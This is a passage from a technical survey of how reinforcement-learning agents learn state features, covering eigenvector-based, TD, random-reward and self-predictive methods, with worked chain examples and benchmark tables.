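The linear layer trained for 3.75 million steps, compared with 50 million for the standard DQN agent. Across 46 games, the features did better on every aggregate measure than features from a random encoder and features learned by imitating the recorded actions, predicting future features, or maximising random rewards. The table gives scores for six games.

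| Game | DQN, 50 million steps | Linear layer on random features | Linear layer on proto-value network | Linear layer on features trained with the game's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demon Attack | 4,428 | 123 | 78,671 | 101,851 |
| Asterix | 2,953 | 523 | 15,401 | 13,096 |
| Boxing | 74.7 | −30.2 | 87.2 | 99.5 |
| Q*bert | 8,310 | 172 | 3,503 | 14,394 |
| Breakout | 96.4 | 6.5 | 16.4 | 296.8 |
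| Amidar | 894 | 44 | 64 | 169 |

The proto-value network beat DQN in 13 of the 46 games and beat the features trained with the game's reward in only seven. The comparison with DQN is hard to interpret because the encoder was a larger network and the 3.75 million steps don't include the recorded play. The comparison with reward-trained features is easier to interpret, and it suggests that features that ignore the reward lack something useful in most games.

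It is also unclear how much of the success the theory explains. Farebrother and colleagues replaced the random networks with hash functions, which assign screens to sets regardless of how they look, so changing a single pixel can move a screen in or out of a set. The resulting sets are closer to the equally likely sets in the proof, but the hash functions did much worse than the random networks, though still better than random features. Random convolutional networks tend to put similar-looking screens in the same set, and this visual similarity does not come from the transition structure.

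In tests on five games, an encoder twice the standard width did best with only 10 tasks, and one eight times the standard width did best with 50 to 100, although in theory more tasks should always be better. Farebrother and colleagues say they don't know why more tasks made the features worse. Learning the best policy's value for each task instead of the random policy's also gave a much lower median score, probably because training was less stable.

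Freezing the features made this a clean test of what they contain, but later agents usually don't freeze theirs. Nabati and colleagues, for example, keep training their Bellman-complete features while the agent plays.

### The same losses in self-supervised learning

Self-supervised learning trains a network on unlabelled data, often by making its outputs similar for two altered copies of the same picture and different for unrelated pictures. If consecutive states replace the two copies, this is very close to graph drawing. *Spectral Ghost in Representation Learning* (Dai, Li and Schuurmans, 2026) shows that many of these methods are ways to find the leading eigenvectors or singular vectors of the same object, the probability of seeing two items together divided by the product of their separate probabilities.

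Their simplest case is the spectral contrastive loss,

−2 × average over pairs (s, s′) of φ(s)·φ(s′) + average over independent u and v of (φ(u)·φ(v))².

Up to a constant, the spectral contrastive loss is the squared error of a low-rank factorisation of the transition matrix, rescaled by how common each state is. When the penalty weight b is ½, the graph drawing objective equals half this loss plus d/2. To see this, expand the square in G, which gives the average of |φ|² minus the average of φ(s)·φ(s′). The penalty contains a term equal to minus the average of |φ|², which cancels the first of these.

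With this b, a learned eigenvector with Laplacian eigenvalue λ has squared length 1 − λ. On the chain, the first two eigenvectors have lengths 1 and 0.84 and the other two vanish, so a network with four outputs would learn only two independent features. For two altered copies of a picture, 1 − λ is never negative, because both copies depend on the same original. For consecutive states it can be negative, and the loss ignores any pattern that tends to change sign at every step. This doesn't matter if the aim is to find smooth features.

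The table lists the other identities relevant to Laplacian features. VICReg, Barlow Twins and BYOL are methods for learning from images without directly comparing unrelated ones.

| Method | What Dai and colleagues prove | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Laplacian embedding | It solves the graph drawing problem | A neighbourhood graph supplies the probabilities |
| VICReg | Its squared distance between paired outputs is equivalent to their inner product | The outputs are orthonormal; the penalty only encourages this |
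| Barlow Twins | Its minimum spans the leading eigenvectors | The outputs are fully decorrelated; in practice the method only standardises each one |
| BYOL | It converges to the span of the leading eigenvectors | Linear predictor, no normalisation, exact updates |

Dai and colleagues also explain why some of these methods need large batches. VICReg and Barlow Twins square a batch average, which adds an error inversely proportional to the batch size. For the chain's second eigenvector, the expected penalty on its length would be 0.5 divided by the batch size, even though the length is exactly right. Dai and colleagues remove this error from VICReg by leaving out the products of a sample with itself, and they list the result as a new method. Wu and colleagues' penalty already avoided the error by using two independent states.

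The link to the eigenvectors is less direct for SimCLR and for the similar contrastive losses common in reinforcement learning. Like the energy-based methods of Gao and colleagues, these use the exponential of φ(s)·φ(s′), so the theory's linear features are infinitely many functions of φ, not φ itself. A linear layer on the network's output φ is only a first-order approximation to a linear function of those features, so a good contrastive representation may not be a good set of linear features.

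## What features does value learning produce by itself?

The methods in the last section train a network on losses whose solutions are known eigenvectors. DQN and most similar agents have no such loss. Only the value loss trains their features, and the transition structure enters that loss only through the bootstrapped target. Under some conditions this is enough to move the features towards eigenvectors of P^π, but ordinary agents only partly meet those conditions.

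### How TD errors shrink

The simplest case is an agent that stores one estimate per state and updates all of them with a very small step size. The estimates then change smoothly, and Lyle and Rowland describe their path by a differential equation:

dV/dt = r + γP^π V − V = −(I − γP^π)(V − V^π).

The second form uses r = (I − γP^π)V^π. The solution is

V_t − V^π = exp(−t(I − γP^π)) (V₀ − V^π),

so the part of the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ shrinks by a factor of exp(−(1 − γλ)t). Time is the number of updates multiplied by the step size, so with a step size of 0.1, t = 5 means 50 updates of every state. For the random walk on the chain, the table gives the share of each error component that remains.

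| Eigenvalue of P^π | Rate 1 − γλ | Left at t = 1 | Left at t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 90% | 61% |
| 0.707 | 0.36 | 70% | 16% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 37% | 0.7% |
| −0.707 | 1.64 | 19% | 0.03% |

The smooth parts of the error last longest, so the remaining error gradually aligns with the top eigenvector. If all estimates start at zero, the angle between the error and the constant vector is 20° at first, 5.5° by t = 5, and 0.1° by t = 20. If the agent learns K separate estimates from different random starting values, their errors come to span the same space as the top K eigenvectors.

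Monte Carlo learning instead moves each estimate towards the full return that the agent observed. On average its equation is dV/dt = V^π − V, so every component of the error shrinks by a factor of exp(−t). The estimates therefore move in a straight line to V^π, and the error keeps its original shape. Both methods end at the same values, but only TD reshapes the error according to the transition structure on the way. Even if every reward were zero, TD would smooth randomly initialised estimates towards a constant before they reached zero.

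Lyle and Rowland order the eigenvalues by absolute size, which would tie 0.707 with −0.707 on the chain. Under the flow, the order depends on signed value, and the components along the two eigenvectors decay at rates that differ by a factor of 4.5. The rates are equal if the agent bootstraps from two steps ahead instead of one. Both are then 1 − (γλ)² = 0.595, so the least smooth eigenvector lasts as long as the second.

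The same rates have a drawback early in training. At t = 1, starting from zero, the TD estimates on the chain are (0.00, 0.02, 0.14, 0.79), a spike at the rewarded state, while the Monte Carlo estimates are already (0.97, 1.18, 1.66, 2.51). *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that tabular TD learns the broad pattern last, whereas neural networks tend to learn broad patterns first and memorise details later. Lyle (2022) argues in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* that the unstructured early targets make deep agents prone to memorisation. She proposes distillation, which trains a new network to copy a finished agent's outputs.

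### When features and weights learn together

In a deep network the same loss changes both Φ and w. Write δ = r + γP^πΦw − Φw for the vector of TD errors. Lyle and Rowland's idealised model, which treats the features in each state as free parameters, is then

dΦ/dt = α δwᵀ and dw/dt = β Φᵀδ,

with learning rates α and β. With a single value function, every feature moves along the same vector δ, scaled by that feature's own weight. A feature with zero weight does not move at all.

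Multiplying out the two equations also shows that ΦᵀΦ/α − wwᵀ/β never changes. The lengths of the features and the angles between them can therefore change only as far as the weights do. When rewards are rare, the agent can fit a near-zero value function by shrinking its weights, and once the weights are close to zero, the features stop changing, whatever they represent.

The two equations are non-linear together, so Lyle and Rowland simplify. They give the network M linear outputs, called heads, which all predict the same value function from the same features. Each head has its own random weights, which stay fixed throughout training. As M grows, the sum of w wᵀ over the heads approaches the identity matrix (with weights of variance 1/M), and the flow becomes

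dΦ/dt = −(I − γP^π)Φ + rεᵀ,

where ε is a random vector with one entry per feature. Without rewards, each feature now follows the tabular TD equation, so the span of K features converges to the span of the top K eigenvectors. For symmetric transitions these are the proto-value functions.

The result is weaker than it sounds because the features also shrink to zero. On the chain with two features, the constant component has 14% of its original size at t = 20, and the component along the second eigenvector has 0.07%. The span still contains both, but the second has shrunk about 200 times more than the first, so both features look constant. With a reward, the features converge to V^πεᵀ instead of zero, so each one becomes a multiple of V^π. Bellemare and colleagues rejected this value-as-feature representation.

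Adding different tasks does not necessarily help. If the heads predict the values of several policies, the limiting flow contains only the average of their transition matrices. On the chain, heads for "always left" and "always right" would move the features exactly as heads for the random walk do. Likewise, heads with different discount factors move the features as if they all used the average discount factor. To avoid this, Lyle and Rowland suggest starting the weights for different tasks in perpendicular subspaces, so that each task shapes its own part of the representation.

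### Random rewards

A better way to stop the collapse is to give each head its own random reward function, often called a random cumulant. The flow then settles at

Φ∞ = (I − γP^π)^-1 Z,

where Z has one column per feature, filled with independent Gaussian noise. Each feature becomes the value function of a random reward, whether or not the environment pays any reward itself. If the rewards in different states are independent with equal variance, the features' covariance is the resolvent times its transpose. As for an unknown goal state, its top eigenvectors, the left singular vectors of the resolvent, are the best features on average for such a reward.

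The features are a random sample from this distribution, not the top singular vectors. On the chain, an average feature has 92% of its squared length along the constant vector, so a small set of features will represent that vector well and other directions less reliably.

Lyle and Rowland tested whether such features help an agent whose policy is improving by running policy iteration on a chain of 30 states, with a reward of 2 at the left end and 1 at the right. They took four features from each policy in the sequence and measured the angle between the span of those features and the value functions of the other policies. Singular vectors of the resolvent generally transferred better than eigenvectors or random features. But when they added the current value function as a feature, the eigenvectors were better at predicting the next policy's value function. An agent has roughly that combination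 during TD learning, because its estimate is V^π plus an error made of top eigenvectors.

They then tested random cumulants on Atari. They added the extra heads to Double DQN and used the change in a random network's output from one screen to the next as the rewards. They compared this agent with plain Double DQN, two agents with many heads for the game's own value, and a distributional agent, which predicts the spread of returns. The theory predicts an advantage where rewards are rare. The random-cumulant agent generally did well on the two sparse games, Montezuma's Revenge and a version of Pong that hid all negative rewards, and particularly well on the first. It also did better than they expected on the games with frequent rewards, though its training on Seaquest was unstable.

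This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from only two sparse games. Lyle and Rowland also made sparse versions of Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest and Q\*bert, and no agent learned to play any of them. The experiment measured scores, not features, so the heads may have helped for another reason, such as better exploration. Lyle and Rowland did vary the number of heads, but Farebrother and colleagues note that earlier work on random cumulants had not studied how representational capacity varies with the number of tasks.

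### Letting the weights learn

The theorems above assume that the heads' weights are fixed. Lyle and Rowland simulated the flow with both fixed and learned weights in a grid of four rooms with 105 states, using 10 features and no reward. With 20 heads and learned weights, a feature soon resembled a smooth eigenvector but later converged to the least smooth one, whose eigenvalue is the most negative. With fixed weights and enough heads, the features approached the smooth eigenvectors, as the theory predicts. With a single head, the features barely moved.

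I find the drift to the least smooth eigenvector hard to explain. With only one feature φ and no reward, the flow is dφ/dt = −αs(I − γP^π)φ, where s is the sum of the squared weights. Learning the weights instead of fixing them then changes how fast φ moves, but not its path. So the drift must come from interactions between features, or perhaps from numerical error as the features become tiny. Lyle and Rowland leave the explanation to future work.

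Tang and Munos (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Representation Dynamics under TD-learning*, study the full flow without fixing the weights. Their first result concerns reversible processes, where every transition is equally frequent in both directions. In that case the TD flow is true gradient descent, despite the stop-gradient, on the error

E = ½ (Φw − V^π)ᵀ D (I − γP^π)(Φw − V^π),

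where D contains the long-run fraction of time spent in each state. So E falls until the flow reaches a point where it stops. E counts smooth errors lightly. On the chain, an estimate that is wrong by the same amount in every state contributes only a sixteenth as much as an equally large error shaped like the fourth eigenvector. In 100 random environments that were very probably not reversible, E still tended to fall, though not at every step.

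With one reward, the flow stops as soon as the span contains V^π, so a low error is little evidence about the other features. To study the representation itself, Tang and Munos let the weights adapt so much faster than the features that w is always at the TD fixed point. The TD error is then perpendicular to every feature when states are weighted by D, so the features change only in directions perpendicular to all of them. This keeps ΦᵀΦ constant, so features that start out perpendicular remain so and cannot collapse. Some self-predictive losses depend on the same property.

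Suppose further that P^π is symmetric and that RRᵀ is the identity, where R has one column per reward function. One reward of 1 for each state satisfies this. Tang and Munos prove two things under these assumptions:

- The trace of Φᵀ(I − γP^π)^-1Φ never decreases. Among perpendicular unit features, the top eigenvectors have the largest trace.
- The flow stops exactly when the features span an invariant subspace of P^π.

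The chain with a single unit-length feature φ shows why. Let q = φᵀ(I − γP^π)φ be the feature's average decay rate. The feature's component along an eigenvector of P^π with eigenvalue λ grows if 1 − γλ is below q and shrinks if it is above q, so smoother components grow relative to the rest. A feature that starts exactly at the fourth eigenvector stays there. But if it has even a small constant component, that component grows until the feature is constant, and the objective rises from 0.61 to 10.

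Random rewards meet the condition on RRᵀ as their number goes to infinity, but a small number seems to be enough in practice. In random environments with 30 states and two features, eight random rewards brought the normalised objective above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum for symmetric transitions.

On Atari, adding random value predictions to DQN improved only marginally on DQN with a tuned learning rate, across 15 games with three seeds each. Tang and Munos also tried raising the learning rate of the output heads, which brings the agent closer to their theory. This usually made the agent worse, because the heads then did much of the fitting and left the layers below with less to learn from.

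### TD and Monte Carlo features

If transitions are not symmetric, the learning rule affects which features emerge. *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Le Lan, Tu and colleagues, 2023) compares three rules for training features on many value functions at once. The table gives the results for one task per state, with all states equally common in the data.

| Rule | Target for each estimate | Features |
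|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | The full return | Top left singular vectors of the resolvent |
| TD | Reward plus discounted next estimate, treated as a constant | An invariant subspace of P^π |
| Residual gradient | The same as TD, but the gradient also passes through the target | Any span is equally good |

The last row follows from their general result that the features are the resolvent times the top singular vectors of the reward matrix. With one task per state, that matrix is the identity and all its singular values are equal. So the stop-gradient is responsible for the eigenvectors in TD features.

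Monte Carlo and TD features are the same if P^π is symmetric, but usually differ otherwise. For the chain agent that steps right with probability 0.8, the single best Monte Carlo feature is proportional to (0.71, 0.79, 0.90, 1), whereas TD learns the constant feature. Proto-value networks learn by TD, but the result connecting them to singular vectors applies to fixed targets. For an asymmetric process such as a video game, the theory of Le Lan and colleagues suggests that the networks' features should be closer to an invariant subspace.

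For TD learning, Le Lan and colleagues prove that every invariant subspace except the top one is unstable. The proof assumes that P^π has a full set of real eigenvectors and, as in Tang and Munos's analysis, that the weights stay converged while the features are learned. In 30 randomly generated 50-state environments with such eigenvectors, the three rules learned different features, as predicted.

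Which features are better depends on how the agent later estimates values. The singular vectors are best if it fits returns by least squares, but neither they nor the invariant subspaces are optimal if it uses TD. In a four-state example, the invariant subspaces had lower error than the singular vectors as the left and right singular vectors of the resolvent moved further apart.

### Features that never settle

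The theorem requires real eigenvectors, and Le Lan and colleagues show what can happen without them. Three states form a ring, and the agent always moves on to the next one:

```
        0  1  0
P^π =   0  0  1
        1  0  0
```

The eigenvalues are 1 and the complex pair −0.5 ± 0.87i. Averaging over the next state shifts a pattern around the ring, so (1, −1, 0) becomes (−1, 0, 1). Constant vectors are unchanged and form one invariant subspace. The only other invariant subspace smaller than the whole space is the plane of patterns that sum to zero, where averaging rotates every vector by 120 degrees.

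On this ring, TD with one feature learns the constant. With two, it can settle only if P^π maps the second feature into the span of both, and no such feature exists. If the first feature is the constant and the second is a zero-sum pattern, the TD flow rotates the second at constant speed in the plane of zero-sum patterns, so it never settles. Monte Carlo learning can settle on the same ring because all zero-sum directions have the same singular value, so its second feature can stop at any of them. On a one-way ring of four states, two TD features also rotate, but three can settle.

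Le Lan and colleagues prove that the TD value error, averaged over rewards, stays the same throughout the rotation. This guarantee holds only if the weights keep up with the features as they rotate.

### Choosing the rewards

The tabular theory requires as many reward functions as there are states. Le Lan and colleagues bound the error from using only T random ones with Monte Carlo learning. The important quantity is the ratio σ_{d+1}/σ_d, where d is the number of features and σ_d is the dth singular value of the resolvent. When this ratio is small, a few random rewards are enough to learn nearly the right span. The bound is loose, however. For two features on the chain, it is 0.17 with 100 random rewards (the largest possible distance is 1), although four rewards, one per state, would give the exact span.

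The bound doesn't cover TD, and in experiments the ranking of rewards differed between Monte Carlo and TD learning. In the four-room grid with five features, rewards of 1 on random sets of states were the worst overall for Monte Carlo but worked well for TD at many of the task counts tested. The TD result fits the success of proto-value networks, whose random tasks also reward sets of states. Unscaled Gaussian rewards were the worst for TD. Perpendicular rewards were the best for both methods when there were enough of them.

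With few tasks, the best rewards for Monte Carlo learning are the top right singular vectors of the resolvent. For TD, Le Lan and colleagues recommend rewards that span the top invariant subspace, so the designer would already have to know the features the agent is supposed to learn. As a practical substitute, they grouped states by features from contrastive learning, which partly reflect the dynamics, and defined a reward for each group. In the four-room grid and on a sparse-reward mountain car, every kind of pre-training they tested helped DQN learn faster. Rewards based on these groups or on the exact singular vectors helped more than Gaussian rewards or rewards based on learned sets of states that ignored the dynamics.

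### A real network, one gradient step at a time

All of these analyses let the features in each state change freely, and the results that link TD features to eigenvectors require the weights to be frozen or fully converged. *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows an actual neural network through individual gradient steps, but only in a very special environment.

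An episode has H stages, and at each one the agent sees a random point x on a sphere in d dimensions. The next point depends only slightly on x and the action. The environment is built so that the average TD target is always a constant plus a quadratic function, xᵀCₐx, where the matrix Cₐ depends on the action and is unknown to the agent. Each stage has its own network with one hidden layer of m rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Every network initially outputs exactly zero. In each round the agent collects n episodes with random actions, takes one gradient step on all weights together and copies the result to the target network. After K rounds it stops learning and acts greedily.

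The main results hold with high probability if n, m and the batch size are large enough:

- The first informative update makes the hidden features correlate with the quadratic part of the target.
- That update predicts the target better than one that changes only the output layer. Its response to the quadratic part is 2(d + 1) times as large, or 22 times for d = 10.
- In a version with two actions and a reward only at the last stage, the signal reaches one earlier stage per round, even though the later networks are still inaccurate. The error bound contains a term exp(−cK/(Hd)), with c a constant, plus sampling and width errors that grow with K.

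The third result depends on the maximum in the target. For an agent that keeps acting at random, both actions have the same value at every stage before the last, so there is nothing to learn at those earlier stages. But if the two actions have estimated values c + βg(x) and c − βg(x), their maximum is c + β|g(x)|. Because g is skewed, this maximum correlates with g and gives the previous stage a quadratic target. This effect has no counterpart in earlier theory about fixed policies.

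Li and colleagues use the error bound to derive a bound on regret, the total reward lost over T episodes compared with the best policy. The regret bound grows as d³H^{1/3}T^{2/3}, up to logarithmic factors, but it is less useful than this rate suggests. In the two-action environment, the effect of an action on the final reward shrinks by a factor of at least 96 with each stage further from the end, so early decisions hardly matter. For d = 10, the number of episodes they show to be sufficient is of the order of 10^14 for each stage, ignoring constants and logarithms. Li and colleagues report no experiments, and because each stage has its own network, the theory doesn't cover features that one network shares across a task.

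## What features come from predicting future features?

Random rewards stop an agent's features from collapsing because they give each feature a different value function to fit. Self-predictive learning uses no rewards at all. The agent encodes a state as φ(s), applies a predictor to it, and trains both so that the result matches φ(s′), its own encoding of the next state. With a linear predictor K, the loss is

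L(Φ, K) = average over transitions of ‖Kᵀφ(s) − φ(s′)‖².

The self-predictive loss can be minimised by features that carry no information about the state. If φ(s) is the same vector in every state, a predictor that copies its input is always right and the loss is zero. In TD learning the reward rules this out, because a constant value function satisfies the Bellman equation only if every state gives the same reward. Nothing in the self-predictive loss rules out constant features, yet agents trained with it do well. *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to how the algorithm minimises the loss.

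### How the update avoids collapse

Their explanation requires the predictor to learn much faster than the features, so that K is always the least-squares fit. It also requires a stop-gradient that holds the target φ(s′) fixed, so that the features move only along the prediction errors. As in Tang and Munos's TD flow with fast weights, those errors are perpendicular to every feature, so ΦᵀΦ stays constant. The features can rotate, but two that start out different cannot become identical.

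Tang and colleagues tested this on 100 random environments with two features that started perpendicular. The features stayed nearly perpendicular during training, but began to align when the researchers removed the stop-gradient or added noise to the predictor. Larger learning rates also made the features align, so the theorem describes a limit of small learning rates that real training only approximates.

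Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models*, trained an encoder to predict its own future features. Even with a stop-gradient and a slowly updated target network, the average cosine similarity between the features of different states rose throughout training, which they call a mild form of collapse. To prevent it, they penalise the difference between the average of φφᵀ and the identity matrix, much as the graph drawing objective does. A weight of 0.01 on this penalty was enough.

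### Which eigenvectors the features find

To work out where the features rotate to, Tang and colleagues assume that:

- the features of each state are free parameters, and the policy is fixed;
- the predictor is linear and always optimal, and the step size is infinitely small;
- the features start perpendicular, with unit length;
- all states are equally common in the data;
- P^π is symmetric.

The predictor is then K = ΦᵀP^πΦ, and the features follow

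dΦ/dt = (I − ΦΦᵀ)P^πΦKᵀ.

The first factor removes everything inside the span, so the flow stops at any set of eigenvectors. Elsewhere, the flow always increases the sum of the squared entries of K, which Tang and colleagues call the trace objective. This sum is largest at the span of the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value.

The absolute value of an eigenvalue matters because a pattern that reverses at every step is as predictable as one that persists. On the chain, the eigenvalues are 1, 0.707, 0 and −0.707. The trace objective is 1.5 whether the constant eigenvector is paired with the second eigenvector or with the fourth, which changes sign at every step. But the first pair misses only 1% of the squared norm of V^π, while the second misses 12%.

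Features can also converge to an eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue when a better one is available. With a single feature of unit length, K is the number k = φᵀP^πφ, and the feature's component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ grows at the rate k(λ − k). If k is positive, the smooth components come to dominate and the feature becomes constant. If k is negative, every component smoother than average shrinks, and the feature converges to the fourth eigenvector. k cannot change sign because k² never decreases. About 26% of random starting features on the chain have a negative k. In the TD flow with many rewards, by contrast, any small constant component displaces the fourth eigenvector.

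Tang and colleagues illustrate this problem with a two-state example whose eigenvalues are 1 and −0.8. A feature that starts near the second eigenvector converges to that eigenvector. They write that it converges to a mixture of the two eigenvectors at which k is zero, but this contradicts their own theorem, since k² starts at about 0.64 and cannot fall to zero. Their broader point, that learning need not reach the top eigenvectors, still holds.

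The trace objective can fall when transitions are asymmetric. In 100 random environments of this kind, it usually rose well above its starting value, but not steadily and not always to the maximum.

### Predicting backwards as well

One cause of trouble with asymmetric transitions is that a single representation has to serve two purposes. Tang and colleagues give this example:

```
        0  1/2  1/2
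P^π =   0  1/2  1/2
        1   0    0
```

A good left singular vector groups states 1 and 2 because they lead to the same states, while the matching right singular vector groups states 2 and 3 because they are reached from the same states. A single self-predictive feature cannot make both groupings, and across 100 random initializations its objective mostly stayed near its initial value.

The bidirectional algorithm learns two representations. The first predicts the second's features of the next state, and the second predicts the first's features of the previous state. The representations don't collapse, by the same argument as before. P^π no longer has to be symmetric, but its columns, like its rows, must sum to 1 so that the backward process is also a Markov chain. The corresponding trace objective then never decreases, and the top singular vectors of P^π maximize it. On the three-state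 example, the objective rose steadily.

The second representation also removes the trap on the chain. The two features in a pair can have opposite signs, so a pattern with a negative eigenvalue has a positive singular value. With one pair of features, the fourth eigenvector is now unstable, and the pair converges to the constant. But the second and fourth eigenvectors still tie because their singular values are equal.

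In the large test, each agent learned all 30 tasks of DMLab-30 at once, in 3D environments that it saw only partially. The baseline, BYOL-RL, already predicts its own future features, and it did significantly better on most tasks than the same agent without this prediction. Adding backward prediction improved scores on some tasks by as much as 0.4, where 1 is the gap between random play and a human, but it made about as many others worse, and the two agents were comparable overall. These results are good evidence for self-prediction but weak evidence for backward prediction, the part that the theory added.

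### The constant direction

The constant vector has eigenvalue 1 under every policy, so it always comes first in the trace objective. Song, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *R2R2*, build a method on this observation. VICReg and Barlow Twins subtract each feature's average over the batch before measuring how the features correlate, which removes exactly the constant component. Song and colleagues leave the subtraction out. Their penalty is the average, over all pairs of different features i and j, of the square of

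(sum over the batch of φᵢφⱼ) / (N − 1),

where N is the batch size. They also keep VICReg's variance term, which penalises any feature that varies too little across the batch.

They argue that centring deletes information about the global dynamics. This explanation is doubtful because the subtraction happens inside the penalty and is not applied to the features themselves. Suppose one feature on the chain is the constant plus the second eigenvector, and another is the constant plus the third, with each part scaled to an average square of 1. The centred penalty is zero because the two varying parts are uncorrelated. Without centring, the average product is 1 and the penalty pushes the features apart. Leaving out the subtraction therefore discourages the mild collapse that Jajoo and colleagues observed, in which features share a constant component. The variance term also penalises a purely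 constant feature.

Whatever the reason, the penalty helps when an agent reuses its experience heavily, which tends to cause overfitting. Song and colleagues compared agents making 1 and 20 gradient updates per environment step on 11 simulated control tasks. The table gives mean scores at 20 updates. Scores are scaled so that the original agent, without the penalty or any added self-prediction, scores 1 at one update per step. TD7 is an agent with a built-in self-predictive loss, and SimbaV2 is a stronger agent without one.

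| Agent | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| TD7 | 1.02 | 1.24 |
| TD7 with layer normalisation | 0.88 | 1.10 |
| SimbaV2 with self-prediction added | 1.34 | 1.38 |

SimbaV2 alone scored 1.20, so most of the improvement came from self-prediction. The last gain, from 1.34 to 1.38, is small compared with the confidence interval of 1.19 to 1.61. Song and colleagues attribute its small size to a performance ceiling. In a separate test on one task, centring made the agent worse.

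### Predicting rewards too

MR.Q, the agent of Fujimoto and colleagues, ties its features to the reward by predicting it as well as future features. It computes an embedding z_s of the state and an embedding z_sa of the state and action. A linear layer on z_sa predicts, over several steps, the reward, the next state's embedding and whether the episode ends. The value loss does not train the embeddings.

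The idea comes from Parr and colleagues' result that TD learning and a linear model built on the same features give the same values. Fujimoto and colleagues bound the error of those values by 1/(1 − γ) times the largest error in predicting the reward and the next features, with the feature error scaled by the largest value weight. If linear functions of z_sa predicted both exactly, the value function would therefore be linear in z_sa.

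The exact version would have to predict z_s′a′, the embedding of the next state together with the next action. That target changes whenever the policy does, and training it jointly with the prediction invites collapse. MR.Q predicts z_s′ instead, taking the target from an older copy of the encoder. This is where linearity is lost. If the state's value were z_s·v for some weights v, then the action value would be

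Q(s, a) = z_sa·(w_r + γWv),

where w_r holds the weights that predict the reward and W those that predict z_s′. But nothing in the loss makes the state's value linear in z_s. MR.Q therefore uses a non-linear value network, for which a weaker condition is enough. If z_sa determines the expected reward and the probabilities of the next embedding, and the policy depends only on z_s, then some function of z_sa equals Q^π.

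Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this relaxation matters. Each entry in the table is the change in mean score when they altered one part of MR.Q. A score of 1 equals the TD3 agent's performance on Gym, the maximum return on the DeepMind Control Suite, and human performance on Atari.

| Change to MR.Q | Gym | Control Suite, states | Control Suite, images | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear value function | −1.17 | −0.58 | −0.41 | −1.35 |
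| No reward or feature prediction | −0.56 | −0.19 | −0.07 | −0.78 |
| Non-linear predictors | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.07 |

Using a linear value function reduced performance more than removing the prediction losses, so value is evidently far from linear in the learned embeddings. Fujimoto and colleagues interpret the last row as evidence that an approximately linear relationship matters more than extra capacity, but it is equally consistent with the linearity of the predictors making no difference.

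### Predicting further ahead

Predicting n steps ahead instead of one replaces P^π with its nth power, which changes which eigenvectors come first. The BYOL-γ method in *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues, 2025) picks n at random, with probability (1 − γ)γ^(n−1). This replaces P^π with the successor representation, counted from the next state and scaled so that its rows sum to 1.

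| Target, for the random walk on the chain | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|
| One step ahead | 1, 0.707, 0, −0.707 |
| Two steps ahead | 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5 |
| Random number of steps, γ = 0.9 | 1, 0.194, 0, −0.043 |

Two-step prediction leaves the second and fourth eigenvectors tied, but the random horizon separates them clearly and reduces the share of random starting features that get stuck on the fourth eigenvector from 26% to under 5%.

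Several recent methods use self-prediction for zero-shot reinforcement learning, in which the agent trains without rewards and later fits a new reward as a linear function of its features. One of them, BYOL-γ, approximates the successor representation of the policy that gathered the data, or a mixture of successor representations if several policies gathered it. Another, Jajoo and colleagues' RLDP, predicts future features from a sequence of actions and so does not depend on a policy. *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that action-conditional prediction captures spectral information about each action's own transition matrix, which suggests that RLDP captures similar information. However, these matrices are rarely symmetric and may lack a full set of eigenvectors, as in the case of the chain's matrix for always moving right.

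Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues (2025), in *TD-JEPA*, predict the discounted future features under a whole family of policies, one for each task vector z. The network minimises

‖T(φ(s), a, z) − ψ(s′) − γT(φ(s′), a′, z)‖²,

with a stop-gradient on everything after the first term and a′ chosen by policy z. This is the TD loss for successor features, so the predictor T approximates them. The encoder φ describes the current state, and a separate encoder ψ defines which rewards the agent can represent. A second loss swaps their roles.

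In a tabular version with linear predictors, Bagatella and colleagues prove that the encoders φ and ψ cannot collapse, and that the updates match those of a method that fits every policy's successor measure as φT_zψᵀ. All policies share φ and ψ, and each has its own small matrix T_z. The simplest form of this second result assumes that every policy has a symmetric transition matrix, which is unrealistic for policies that head towards goals.

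The next table compares these objects by mean return on 20 Control Suite tasks and by success rate (%) on 45 OGBench navigation and manipulation tasks. BYOL is one-step prediction.

| Method | What it approximates | Control Suite, states | Control Suite, images | OGBench, states | OGBench, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | One-step transitions of the data-gathering policy | 619 | 514 | 26.4 | 40.3 |
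| RLDP | Transitions given the actions | 610 | 526 | 27.1 | 39.1 |
| BYOL-γ | Successor representation of the data-gathering policy | 645 | 582 | 30.4 | 41.6 |
| TD-JEPA | Successor measures of many policies | 661 | 629 | 38.0 | 41.3 |

Longer horizons generally helped, and modelling the agent's own policies helped further, except on OGBench from images, where the four methods performed similarly. The methods also differ in their losses and in how they train successor features, so the table does not isolate the effect of the spectral object.

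Nakshbandi, An and Du (2026), in *Sparse-TD-JEPA*, add a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of ψ(s), after scaling each state's vector to a fixed length. This raised the two state-based averages to 714 and 48.4%. They argue that dense features spread the inferred reward over irrelevant coordinates. But a least-squares fit depends only on the span of the features, so rotating them towards sparse coordinates would not change the inferred reward, and the penalty must have changed the span as well. They also find that the inferred reward follows the distance to the goal, or the true reward, more closely in most domains. This advantage stays about the same size as the number of labelled states grows, which suggests that it comes from different features rather than a less noisy fit.

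## What has been found inside trained deep agents?

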